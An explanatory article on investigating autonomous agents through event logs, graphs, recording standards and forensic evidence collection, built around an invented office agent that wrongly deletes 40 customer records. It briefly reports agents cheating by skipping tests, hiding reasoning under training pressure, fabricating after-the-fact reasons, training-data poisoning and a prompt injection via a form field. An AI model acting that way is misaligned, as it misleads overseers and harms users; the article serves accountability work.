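# Event logs and graphs for investigating the behaviour of autonomous agents

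## What investigators want to know about an agent's behaviour

An autonomous agent is a system that repeatedly takes in observations, chooses an action and carries it out, such as a robot in a kitchen or a program that tidies a company's database. In many such systems, a neural network chooses the actions. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which developers set by training on examples instead of writing rules. When this kind of agent does something unexpected, there is often no faulty line of code to find. Investigators work instead from an event log, the ordered collection of events the system recorded, and they may rearrange it as a graph to see how the events connect. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes the task as reconstructing what a system did, why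 it behaved that way, and which part of the system or its supply chain contributed to the outcome.

The idea comes from aviation, where the Australian scientist David Warren conceived a device in the 1950s that would preserve cockpit voices and instrument readings after a crash. His team had a demonstration model by 1957, according to the Defence Science and Technology Group's *Black box flight recorder*, but Australia made recorders compulsory only after an unexplained airliner crash at Mackay in 1960. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that robots should carry an equivalent. For agents built on language models, the networks behind chatbots, *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examined activity logs as one of several ways to learn where, why, how and by whom such agents are used. Research has grown quickly since then, and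 24 of the 71 works reviewed in *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) date from 2026. According to *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026), work on agents' execution records has so far mainly supported debugging, evaluation and the diagnosis of failures, and has done much less for the people who use the agents.

### How an agent works

At an abstract level, all intelligent robots have the same three parts (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020, *Robot Accident Investigation*): sensors that collect data, an internal process that makes decisions, and actuators, such as motors, that receive the resulting commands. Roboticists call the decision-making part a policy. In *Behavior Graphs* (Bauer, Thumm and colleagues, 2026), the policy is a neural network. Its first stage, the observation encoder, turns sensor data into a list of numbers. The network then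 gives a probability to each possible action *a* in the current state *s*, written π(*a* | *s*), and the robot's next action is sampled from those probabilities. The robot moves, the scene changes, and the cycle repeats. One task in the study requires the robot to clear away a ladle, put corn, a carrot and a chili into a pot, and close the lid.

A run (called a "rollout" in robotics papers) is one execution from the instruction to the end. Bauer and colleagues write it as a sequence of pairs, (*s*₁, *a*₁), (*s*₂, *a*₂) and so on up to the last step. Because each action is sampled from a probability distribution, two runs that start from the same position can end differently.

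A language-model agent goes through the same cycle in text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A program around the model, known as the harness or scaffolding, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model receives this text as tokens, whole numbers that stand for pieces of text, and produces more tokens in reply. The reply is either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. The harness, not the model, carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final message.

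At each step, then, the model can use only what it learned in training and the text that the harness supplies, which is called its context window. Engineers also use the term for the limit on that text's length, and Bolin counts both input and output tokens against the limit. Because a long run can reach the limit, Codex compacts the conversation once it passes a certain length, replacing the accumulated items with a shorter, partly encrypted list that stands in for them. An investigator reading the complete record of a long run may therefore see passages that were no longer in the context window when the model took the harmful step.

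Many agents also have a memory outside the context window, such as a file of notes that a later run can load. A wrong note can therefore remain after the run that produced it has ended.

### An invented incident

The table below uses an invented case. An office agent has access to a company's customer database, and a user asks it to remove duplicates. By the end of the run, it has deleted 40 customer records that were not duplicates.

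| Event | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | User message | The user asks the agent to delete duplicate customer records |
| e2 | Memory read | The agent reads its own old note: "status=archived means duplicate" |
| e3 | File read | The agent reads a schema file, which describes the database's fields: archived means inactive |
| e4 | Query result | A query returns 412 rows, 40 of them archived |
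| e5 | Written reasoning | The archived rows are the duplicates, so they can go |
| e6 | Plan | Delete where status=archived |
| e7 | Tool result | A backup check succeeds |
| e8 | Tool call | The delete call removes 40 genuine customers |
| e9 | Tool result | The tool reports success |
| e10 | Message to user | The agent tells the user that the job is done |

Each row is an event, which is a recorded occurrence with a time (left out here), a type, an identifier and content. Together the ten rows form the event log of the run. They are also its transcript, the part of a language-model agent's log that holds messages, written reasoning, tool calls and tool results. A robot's log would instead hold camera images, joint positions and motor commands. Written reasoning, as in e5, is the text that a model produces before it acts, often called "chain of thought". It may not reflect what determined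 the action.

### What happened

Winfield and colleagues explain that accident investigators in established fields such as aviation organise their work around three questions: what happened, why it happened, and how to prevent it from happening again. For an agent that contains a neural network, the "why" has two parts that need different methods: which earlier events led to the outcome, and why the network, given its input at that moment, produced this action rather than another.

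Investigators would naturally use the log to establish what happened. In the invented case, the user has only e10, a report of success, and e9 appears to confirm it, since the database did carry out the command. An investigator needs e8 to see which command the agent sent. Wang and colleagues similarly object to judging agents by their final answers, because even a correct answer does not show whether the tool calls behind it were justified.

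Logs also have gaps, however. Winfield and colleagues work through a fictional accident in which an elderly woman, Rose, falls in her kitchen and her care robot fails to raise the alarm. Data from the robot's recorder show that it kept losing its connection to the hub that links it to the sensors in her flat, and that it asked aloud for help with the connection several times. The recorder has no entry for the fall because the robot never detected it, so the investigators have to learn about it from Rose and the neighbour who found her. The office agent's log has a similar gap. The database tool would have recorded a delete command and a count of 40 rows, but not that the 40 were genuine customers. That information comes from outside the run, and an investigator added the word "genuine" to row e8.

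### Which earlier events led to it

The order of the rows is a poor guide to their importance. The backup check, e7, comes immediately before the deletion, and the misleading note comes six rows earlier. A graph lets the investigator record connections that the order leaves out. In the mathematical sense, a graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by lines, called edges; edges with a direction appear as arrows. Wang and colleagues represent an agent's run as a graph whose nodes are pieces of information, such as documents and tool outputs, and steps of execution, such as tool calls. Every edge has a type, which specifies how the two nodes relate.

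For the office agent, an investigator would draw an arrow from the written reasoning (e5) to the plan (e6) and another from the plan to the delete call (e8), because the same condition on archived records appears in all three. A third arrow would go from the old note (e2) to the written reasoning. Nothing from the backup check (e7) reappears in the delete call, so no arrow would connect them, although the agent might well not have made the call if the check had failed.

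Edges mean different things in different graphs. Bauer and colleagues merge many runs of a robot into one graph whose nodes are recurring behaviours. Each arrow gives the share of observed transitions out of one behaviour that led to another. This graph helps investigators find where a robot tends to fail, but it does not establish that one behaviour caused the next. Winfield and colleagues use a why-because graph for the fictional case of Rose. Each arrow in it is a causal claim, which investigators check by asking whether the later event would have occurred without the earlier one. The graph has two separate outcomes at the top, the fall and the missing alarm. The robot has no part in the chain that leads to the fall. The missing alarm goes back to the lost connection and to sensors that a cleaner's disinfectant had almost certainly damaged.

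Why-because graphs can also include what Winfield and colleagues call "unevents", things that should have happened but did not. In the office case, an important unevent is that the agent never asked the user which meaning of "archived" was right. No log has a row for this omission, so somebody has to notice it and add it to the graph by hand.

Information can influence a decision without justifying it, which is a second source of error in reading graphs that Wang and colleagues discuss at length. A false item in memory, such as the note in e2, may cause an action without being a good reason for it. An arrow from the note to the reasoning would show that the note influenced the deletion, but the investigator would still have to compare the note with the schema file to discover that it was false.

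### Why the network chose as it did

The schema file was also in the context window, so the graph should include an arrow from e3 to e5 as a possible influence, alongside the one from e2. The two inputs contradict each other, and the investigator wants to know why the model acted on the note rather than the schema file.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts an agent's errors by where in the cycle they occur: observation, understanding, decision-making or the execution of the action. The labels describe visible flaws in behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks as people do. The office agent may have given the schema file no weight, which would be an error of observation. It may have treated "inactive" as another word for "duplicate", an error of understanding. Or its computation may have registered the conflict between the two sources and the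 agent may have gone ahead with the deletion anyway, an error of decision-making. These errors have different remedies, but all three could leave exactly the same ten rows.

Investigators can look for an explanation in the agent's written reasoning, which is e5 in the office case. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's plan to cheat by skipping software tests was visible in its chain of thought. But they warn that such text does not always reflect the process that produced the action, and they report a finding that strong training pressure against suspicious reasoning can lead models to hide the behaviour. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, call reasoning traces "necessary but insufficient" and recommend checking each stated intention against the tool call and result that followed it. In the office case, this check finds no mismatch,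 since the agent said it would delete the archived rows and then did so, but the reasoning does not explain why the agent did not go by the schema file.

Explainability methods are meant to explain the network's choice more directly. One common family, feature attribution, scores how much each part of a network's input contributed to its output. If investigators applied such a method to the moment when the office agent's model produced its plan, the note might get a high score and the schema file a low one, which would be at least some evidence about the choice itself.

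Researchers dispute how useful such scores are for a failed run. Chaduvula and colleagues compared feature attribution with inspection of the execution record. On an ordinary classification task, where a model makes one prediction from one input, the feature-attribution methods ranked the inputs consistently, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean identical rankings). On two sets of agent tasks, the same methods could identify broad aspects of behaviour associated with success, such as correct tool use, but did not reliably identify what had gone wrong in a particular run. To inspect the execution records, the researchers had a language model read each one and mark which rules of good conduct the agent had broken, which gave a diagnosis for each run. Inconsistent tracking of the state of the task was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones.

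The comparison is less damaging to feature attribution than it looks, because scoring broad aspects of behaviour across many runs is a different task from scoring the sentences in a model's input at one step. Chaduvula and colleagues accept that scores for single steps can be informative if the investigator also knows which actions were available and what state the agent was in. The 2.7 figure is also a correlation, and it depends on another language model's judgement. It is harder to answer their broader objection that feature attribution explains one output at a time, whereas an agent's failure may build up over many steps. Even a perfect account of why the office agent's model relied on the note in e2 would not explain how a false note got into its memory. To find that out, the investigator has to check the log of an earlier run.

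So the methods depend on one another, and one investigator seldom has all of them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use the example of a financial firm whose AI assistant, built on another company's model, begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can compare logs, prompts and tool calls, and search them for a corrupted document or a malicious instruction. It cannot inspect the model to check whether someone poisoned its training data, but the model's provider can. An outside regulator may have only the assistant's inputs and outputs. Repeating the task may not show what caused the behaviour, since a model's output can vary by chance and the provider may have changed the model in the meantime without telling anyone.

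## Deciding what the agent should record

Investigators can only read what the agent recorded. Its designers therefore have to decide, before any incident, which perceptions, decisions and actions it should record, in how much detail, with which identifiers and clocks, and how long to keep the records.

### The ethical black box for robots

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard that covers many of these choices, field by field, for robots that deal directly with people. The ethical black box is a device or software module that stores timestamped data from the robot. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so recording cannot affect what the robot does.

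The recorder holds three types of record. A single metadata record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person, with contact details. A single "data data" record works like a table of contents, with the number of stored records, the times of the oldest and newest, and the position where the next one will go. All the others are robot data records, which cover the robot's operation:

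| Subject | Fields in a robot data record |
|---|---|
| Perception | Touch, infrared, line-following and temperature sensors; gyroscope and accelerometer; sound clips; camera images |
| Decision | A numerical code for the next action, with an optional reason in words |
| Action | The value demanded of each actuator and the value it actually reached; text replies |
| Commands | Text typed by the user or converted from speech |
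| Condition | Battery level; WiFi connection and signal strength |

In the draft's example, a wheeled robot has eight infrared sensors. Six read 0.05 and the other two read 0.23 and 0.15, and the record gives decision code 20 with the reason "obstacle detected". The record pairs demanded and actual values, which helps an investigator tell, when a robot hits somebody, whether the controller commanded the wrong movement or the motor did not carry out the command.

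However, nearly all of these fields are optional. A robot data record must contain only its size, the date and time, the robot's own clock reading and a checksum (a short code computed from the contents that reveals accidental corruption). A recorder could therefore comply with the draft without storing any decisions. Manufacturers also choose their own decision codes, so an investigator would need the manufacturer's list to read them. The reason field suits a robot whose program has an explicit rule for obstacles. Because a neural policy has no such rule, it would be more useful to record the version of the network, the probabilities it gave to the possible actions, and the action that was sampled.

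Winfield and colleagues suggest recording motors and short-range sensors every two seconds, camera images every ten seconds or less often, and user commands whenever they occur. These defaults may be adequate for a slow machine, but a person can fall in less than two seconds. Recording images more often, however, quickly increases the storage needed. Each image in the draft's example takes up 307,200 bytes, so one camera at the default rate would produce about 2.7 gigabytes a day, and ten images a second would produce a hundred times as much.

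Each robot data record has one time from the recorder's clock and another from the robot's, since the two may disagree. The order of the records also matters. In the draft's example log, the thirteenth record is a user's command to run. It sits between entries for 08:40:38 and 08:40:40, but its timestamp is 08:40:27.1, the same as that of an earlier command to halt. This is presumably a typing error, but a faulty clock could have the same effect. If the log were sorted by time, the two commands would appear simultaneous, and only their original positions would show which came last.

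When the recorder is full, it overwrites the oldest record. The draft leaves the recorder's capacity to the implementer. A recorder with room for 400 records, the number in one of the draft's examples, would fill up in under 14 minutes with motor and sensor readings alone. If an injured person lay undiscovered for an hour and the robot stayed on, the relevant records would have been overwritten.

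Winfield announced the draft in Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) and called it incomplete because it covered only the data and their format. By then the project had built test recorders for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO. He promised further versions, but none seems to have appeared. Draft 0.1 remains a proposal that manufacturers don't have to follow.

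### The input to a language model

The context window is a language-model agent's counterpart to a camera image. To establish what the office agent's model received before it produced the delete call, an investigator needs the exact text the harness assembled. The investigator cannot always rebuild that text from the separate events, because the harness may have shortened a long file, left out an old message or compacted the conversation.

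Besides the contents of the context window, the investigator needs to know which version of the model answered, since a provider can put a new version behind an old name. The investigator also needs the sampling settings, which control how much chance enters the output. The most common one, temperature, determines how often the model departs from its most probable next token. Tool definitions, which describe each tool to the model, can also cause errors. If the delete tool was described as moving rows to a recycle bin, the office agent's decision would look more reasonable.

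For memory, the log should include the text of each item the agent loaded and identify the run that wrote it. Without the run's identity, an investigator could see that the office agent read a false note but would not know which earlier log to open.

The log needs identifiers to connect these records. An agent may make several tool calls at once and receive the results in a different order, so each result should repeat the identifier of its call. An agent may also start a sub-agent to do part of the task. Chan and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that there was a lack of methods for determining when this has happened. If the office agent had passed the deletion to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's log might contain only an instruction to delete archived rows. The false note would be in the parent agent's log, and an investigator would need the parent's identifier to find it.

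OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* is the closest thing to a common format for such records. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project for recording what software does. A span records one operation, such as a call to a model. It has its own identifier and shares a trace identifier with the other spans of the same job. In one of OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples*, the program requests "gpt-4" and the span shows that "gpt-4-0613" produced the response, a detail that an investigator needs.

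The conventions give every field a requirement level. A span must include the operation, the provider and, if available, the requested model. The exact model that answered, the temperature and the number of tokens are recommended. Input messages, output messages, standing instructions and tool definitions are "opt-in", so a program that follows the defaults leaves them out. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data, and advises against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large. A company that turns on message recording still may not get the exact context window, because the recording software is allowed to truncate messages.

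These choices suit engineers who want to know whether a service is slow or expensive, but they are much less useful for investigating an agent's behaviour. On the default settings, the span for the office agent's delete call would record which model answered and how many tokens it used, but not the note, the schema file or the condition in the delete command.

The conventions are also unfinished. Those for model calls have the status "Development", and so do OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 renamed the field for the provider, and version 1.38 added tool definitions. Two logs of the same kind of call can therefore have different field names, so an investigator who compares them has to know which version each program followed. According to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the project has since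 transferred the conventions to a separate repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the transfer to June 2026 and found no official release there as of 21 August.

### The delete call as a full record

The table below shows event e8, the office agent's delete call, with everything an investigator would want. The values, like the case, are invented. The right-hand column gives each item's place in the conventions for model calls, as they stood before the transfer.

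| Item | Value for e8 | In OpenTelemetry's conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Run and event | Run 417, event 8 | Trace and span identifiers |
| Parent | Main agent, fifth model call | Parent span identifier |
| Time on the harness's clock | 14 September 2026, 10:32:07.412 UTC | Start and end of the span |
| Time on the database's clock | 10:32:07.655 UTC | No field |
| Model requested | office-model | Required if available |
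| Model that answered | office-model-2026-08-01 | Recommended |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, no seed | Recommended; a seed is required if the request has one |
| Standing instructions | Version 12, with full text | Opt-in |
| Tool definitions | Full text; the delete tool "removes all rows that match a condition" | Opt-in, and not recommended by default |
| Context window | Ordered list of the stored texts, including e1 to e7 | Opt-in, as input messages |
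| Memory in use | Note 31, written by run 288 on 3 June 2026 | No separate field |
| Tool call | Call c5: delete from customers where status=archived | Opt-in, as output messages |
| Authority | User's account; database role permits deletion; no human approval | No field |
| Result | Event e9, answering call c5: 40 rows, with their row numbers | Opt-in, as input to the next model call |

A seed is a number that a program can send with a request to make the model's random choices more repeatable. According to OpenTelemetry, it makes the same result more likely, but not certain.

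There are two clock readings because the harness and the database keep separate logs. Chan and colleagues suggest that both the organisation running an agent and the provider of a tool should keep records, because the organisation's records help explain how the tool affected the agent and the provider's help explain what the tool did to the world. To combine the two sets of records, an investigator needs either a shared call identifier or the known difference between the clocks. A gap of a quarter of a second does not matter in this run, but it would if another program had been editing the same table.

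### Recording the agent's stated reasons

The table doesn't show why the agent chose to delete. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes that agents write their reasons into fixed fields as they work. In its Agent Execution Record, each step has an intent (why the agent chose the action), an observation (what it concluded from the result) and an inference (how that conclusion changes its strategy). Separate files record the successive plans, the final verdict with its evidence, and the people and systems under whose authority the agent acted.

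In their example, an agent investigates why users cannot connect to a database. It first rules out a fault in network name lookup. At the second step, its intent is to check the listeners, the programs that accept connections, on all three machines. The tool reports that machine 3 has no listener. The agent's observation is that this explains the failed connections, and its inference is that the root cause is still unknown, so it should look more closely at machine 3. The revised plan contains a pointer back to this step. The agent eventually concludes that the machine ran out of memory.

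Fixed fields let a company query thousands of runs at once, for example to find out how often the agent changes its plan after the first step. Vispute and Kadam argue that nobody could reliably extract the same information from ordinary logs afterwards. Two runs might make identical tool calls to check the listeners, one because they come next on a list and the other because an error message pointed to them. This is a good argument against inferring reasons from tool calls alone, but it does not show that the reasons in the new fields are the real ones. Vispute and Kadam accept that an agent may construct a plausible account after the fact or fill the fields with empty phrases.

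Vispute and Kadam therefore add a check on tool calls that does not depend on the agent. One program sits between the agent and its tools and copies every request and response. Another logs each command the agent gives to the operating system, and a third records files that appear, change or disappear. The agent can read these logs but cannot alter them. After the run, a script compares them with the agent's own record and computes a fidelity score between 0 and 1. The score reflects calls the agent invented or left out and details that do not match. They give the example of an agent that reports a search in the Montreal region when its request specified Ashburn.

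The office agent would probably get a perfect score, because the comparison catches false reports of actions, and this agent acted for a bad reason but reported the action truthfully. The observation field for the schema file might still help. If the agent had written there that "archived" means inactive and then planned the deletion without mentioning the conflict, an investigator would know where to look next.

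Unlike the ethical black box, the record can also influence what the agent does next. The agent has to be prompted to fill in the fields, and its answers become part of the text from which the model produces its next action. Vispute and Kadam consider this a minor drawback and write that the added structure often improves the agent's responses. If so, the recorder changes the behaviour it records, and companies should test an agent with the recorder switched on.

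Vispute and Kadam had not carried out their proposed evaluation when they published the paper in March 2026. The plan included rerunning the reasoning of 50 past incidents with a different prompt, measuring the storage needed for 100 real investigations, and having experts rate the stated intent in 50 randomly chosen steps. The paper mentions a preliminary deployment but reports no fidelity scores from it, so the case for the Agent Execution Record rests on its design for now.

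### Agents whose logged reasons produce the action

In belief-desire-intention agents, an older kind of agent, the logged reasons do determine what the agent does. Such an agent has explicit beliefs about the world, explicit goals (its desires) and a library of plans that programmers have written. Each plan has a trigger and a condition. A program called the interpreter looks for a plan whose trigger has occurred and whose condition follows from the agent's current beliefs. An intention is the agent's commitment to a plan.

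*A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a robot that brings its owner beer, up to a limit of ten a day. The plan for fetching a beer applies only if the robot believes that there is beer in the fridge and that the owner has not exceeded the limit. If the owner has exceeded it, another plan sends an apology that cites the Department of Health. The log of a refusal contains the owner's request, the goal, the chosen plan with its condition, the intention and the message. Someone who asks why the robot refused can follow these entries back to the limit. The answer is reliable because the interpreter tested that condition before it chose the plan.

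*Towards a Multi-Level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agent Systems* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, lists the events that such a log should contain. These include each belief the agent adds or removes, and its source; each goal, and why it ended; each selected plan; each intention, and its current state; and all actions and messages. The agent's platform records these events automatically, so programmers do not have to remember to add logging instructions in the right places.

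Recording only actions would not be enough, even for these agents. Ancona, Daoui and colleagues explain in *The Secret Life of Traces* that the choice of a plan may depend on what the agent believed at that moment, so the logger has to save the beliefs as well. Their example is a cleaning robot on a grid. Its log of one reasoning cycle lists its beliefs and plans, records that the robot has moved and that there is garbage in its square, and then shows which of these two changes the interpreter handled first. Every line of the cycle has the same timestamp, to the second, so here too the order of the lines is essential.

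If a broken sensor gives the robot a false belief, these logs will explain the robot's choice without revealing the fault. They also can't explain how a neural network reaches its outputs. Ancona and colleagues built a prototype in which a network chooses the agent's next room from those that the agent's explicit knowledge allows. The log can include the network's estimated value for each permitted move and mark moves that the system chose at random to explore. An investigator can then establish that the agent entered a room because that move had the highest estimated value, but not why the network gave it that value.

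The intent field in an Agent Execution Record resembles a logged intention, but no interpreter checks a language model's stated reason before the model acts. Anyone who has read the beer robot's program can predict that removing its limit would make the fetching plan applicable again. The office agent's log, however, does not show whether the deletion would still have happened without the sentence in e5 about archived rows.

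### Storage and privacy

A rough estimate for the office agent suggests that storage is seldom a good reason to leave out the context window. Suppose the standing instructions and tool definitions take up 20 kilobytes (KB), the schema file 4 KB, the 412 rows from the query 82 KB (about 200 bytes each), and all other messages 4 KB. Identifiers and settings for ten events might add another 20 KB. The whole run would then need 130 KB, and 1,000 such runs would need 130 megabytes (MB). If the harness instead saved the complete context window at each of the run's six model calls, 1,000 runs would need about 400 MB, which would still fit on a cheap memory stick.

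The difference matters more in long runs. If each step adds *b* kilobytes and the log repeats the entire context every time, a run of *n* steps takes up *b* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 kilobytes. With 10 KB per step, this comes to 550 KB for ten steps and about 50 MB for a hundred, compared with 100 KB and 1 MB if the log stores each text once. Vispute and Kadam give similar figures for an idealised ten-step investigation, with about 560 KB for repeated snapshots of the agent's state and 25 to 130 KB for their own record. Much of that saving could come from not repeating earlier text. A designer can get that part of the saving by storing each text once and keeping an ordered list of texts for every model call, provided the list also covers whatever the harness shortened or compacted.

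Privacy is the harder problem. The largest item in the office agent's log is also the most sensitive, because it contains the details of 412 customers. After 1,000 such runs, the log could hold 412,000 rows of customer data, including copies of records that the company has since deliberately deleted from its database. A home robot's camera images and sound clips raise the same problem and are more intimate. Chan and colleagues warn that as agents take over more of what people do, information about the agents may amount to information about their users, which governments or companies could abuse for surveillance.

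A company could remove customers' names and addresses from the log and keep only row numbers and status values. This would be enough to investigate the invented incident, because the log would still show that the query returned 40 archived rows and that the agent deleted them. But in other incidents, the removed text could contain the cause. For example, someone could type an instruction to the agent into the address field of a customer form. If the model followed it, the redacted log would show the deletion but not the reason for it.

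Restricting access therefore seems better than redacting everything from the start. Chan and colleagues propose that most people should see only aggregated or de-identified information, while those who can demonstrate a compelling need could see identifiable records, possibly after a third party approves the request. They also think the amount of detail should depend on the risk of the agent's work. That seems right for the office agent, because deleting rows can do far more harm than reading a file. But explaining the delete call requires a record of the earlier reads, so a log limited to dangerous actions would omit the false note.

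Some customers do not want any log. Chan and colleagues found that model providers were already offering business customers services without logging of inputs or outputs, although Google still kept logs for 72 hours under one such offer. A company that chooses this option may have nothing to examine after an incident unless it keeps its own record of what it sent and received.

### How long to keep the record

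Harm can appear long after a run has ended. Chan and colleagues note that a user may also start a new agent with the memory of an old one, and investigators may then have to combine the logs of both. In the table for e8, for example, run 288 wrote the false note on 3 June, 103 days before the deletion.

The software that Vispute and Kadam describe keeps 50 records by default and deletes them after 14 days unless somebody marks them for preservation. These settings would have deleted the record of run 288 long before anyone knew it mattered. A company that handled hundreds of runs a day would reach the limit of 50 within hours. A more sensible rule would keep the record of any run that wrote to memory for as long as agents can load what it wrote.

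The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets a legal minimum for logging in systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system.

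These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices.

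An agent that removes duplicate customer records would probably not count as high-risk, while one that sorts job applications would. Even for high-risk systems, the Act mostly does not specify what the log must contain. It requires specific items only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 does not mention context windows, model versions or tool definitions, so a provider could argue that a log without them complies.

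## Collecting and protecting the evidence after an incident

Suppose the company discovers on the afternoon of 14 September, a few hours after the office agent's run, that 40 customers are missing from its database. Someone has to stop the agent from doing more damage, preferably without switching it off. Withdrawing its database access and pausing its process would preserve the contents of the computer's memory, whereas a restart would erase them and might also trigger clean-up routines that delete old logs. The company should then suspend every automatic deletion rule that covers the agent's records. Likewise, if a robot's recorder overwrites its oldest data, the operator should stop the overwriting.

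### What to collect first

Investigators of ordinary computers follow an "order of volatility", first collecting whatever will disappear soonest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an equivalent order for AI systems, with nine layers. The table gives an example of each layer from the office case.

| Layer | In the office case | Prospects of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accelerator memory | The network's intermediate values as it produced the delete call | Almost none, unless someone set up recording beforehand |
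| 2. Assembled context window | The exact text before the call, with the note and the schema file | Usually lost with the request unless the software saved it |
| 3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit | The delete command on its way to the database | Only if a capture program was already running |
| 4. Host memory | The harness's working data | Possible in principle, but hard to interpret |
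| 5. Serving logs | Requests, responses and routing decisions | Good if logging was on |
| 6. Retrieval store | Company documents that the agent can search | Good, but the documents keep changing |
| 7. Agent traces and memory | The transcript and the false note | Good if the harness saved them |
| 8. Model weights | The version that answered | Good for the provider, poor for anyone else |
| 9. Training data and history | The examples behind that version | The most stable layer, but it usually stays with the developer |

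An accelerator is a chip, such as a GPU, that runs the neural network. Later requests can overwrite its memory within moments, so most investigators start their search further down the list.

Host memory, the computer's ordinary working memory, can still contain readable prompts after a language model has answered them. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, ran language models on their own machines, put a unique random code into each prompt, and searched the model server's memory for the code after the model had answered. They found 13 or 14 readable copies of every prompt they measured. After 12 users had sent prompts to the same server one after another, its memory still contained text from 11 of them. The copies remain because the software copies a prompt several times while processing it and then releases the memory without erasing it.

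These results are a good reason to copy the memory before anybody restarts the machine, but a real investigator would have a harder job without a unique code to search for. The experiment also depended on access to the model server. If the office agent's model runs on a provider's computers, the company can copy only the harness's memory, and Ibrahim and colleagues did not test how much of the prompt survives there.

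Some useful evidence lies outside the agent. In *FALC*, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) write that investigators often do not know which traces to look for, and they list the traces that each of seven stages in an AI system's life can leave. The list includes backups, version histories, and copies that third parties may still hold after the original owner has deleted its own. They deliberately left the stages unordered so that nobody ignores, for example, the training data just because the harm occurred after deployment. In the office case, a database backup could show that the 40 deleted customers were genuine. The version history of the schema file could show whether the meaning of "archived" had changed since 3 June, when the agent wrote its note.

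### What different investigators can reach

The layers that disappear fastest are often available only to someone who was already recording them, and the most stable layers usually belong to the model's developer. The organisation that first notices the harm may therefore have neither. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three kinds of access:

- **White-box access** covers the model's weights, its training data and the records of its training.
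- **Grey-box access** covers the deployment: logs, prompts, tool calls, memory and settings, but not the weights or training data.
- **Black-box access** covers only inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside.

Investigators often have a mixture of these kinds of access, such as the logs without the standing instructions. The company in the office case has grey-box access. The model's provider has white-box access but may not have kept the conversation. A customer who complains that her account has vanished lacks even full black-box access, because she sees one effect of the agent and none of its text.

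In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's invented case of the financial assistant, three investigations reach different conclusions. The firm that deployed the assistant finds that a suspect document in the retrieval store does not reproduce the behaviour on its own, and that the transaction checks ran as configured. This narrows the possible causes but does not identify the actual one, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate the finding as medium confidence. The provider links the behaviour to poisoned training examples, a finding they rate as high confidence. The regulator builds a substitute model from the inputs and outputs and shows that the harmful advice was systematic. But it cannot determine whether the fault lay in the model or in the text the model received, so its conclusion has low confidence.

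The ratings illustrate the argument and are not based on measurements. The high rating for the provider is debatable. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training examples are often approximate and difficult for others to reproduce. The provider may also have a commercial interest in the answer. The provider should at least hash and preserve the weights and training data so that an outside expert could repeat the analysis.

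The company and any regulator also depend on the provider to tell them which model they are investigating. The office agent's log lists the version as office-model-2026-08-01, but this is only a name the provider supplied. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable and timestamped link between a behaviour and the exact model, settings, retrieved documents and serving conditions that produced it. They say investigators still lack this capability.

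The company should contact the model provider on the first day and ask it to preserve the version of the model the agent used and its records of the agent's call. No standard procedure for such requests exists yet, so the company may have to rely on its contract or on goodwill.

### What investigators can recover from OpenClaw

Most companies that deploy an agent will be in the grey-box position, where they control the agent's computer but not the model. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examined how much evidence an agent's disk contains, using OpenClaw as the test case. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on the user's machine, takes requests through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp, and can edit files and run commands and scheduled tasks.

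Gruber and Hilgert began by reading OpenClaw's source code to find out where it might store data. They then set up a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose whole disk is easy to copy, and performed one action at a time, starting with the installation. They saved an image of the disk after each action and compared it with the image from before, which showed which files the action had created, deleted, renamed or modified, and which timestamps it had changed. They filtered out the operating system's background activity, opened the remaining files and compared the contents with what they had entered. An investigator can use the resulting catalogue of files to examine another installation, even though no "before" image of it exists.

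The proposed examination starts by characterising the agent. Its settings file lists the model, the communication channels and the permissions. OpenClaw keeps backups of this file, so an investigator can estimate the settings at the time of an incident from the latest backup made before it.

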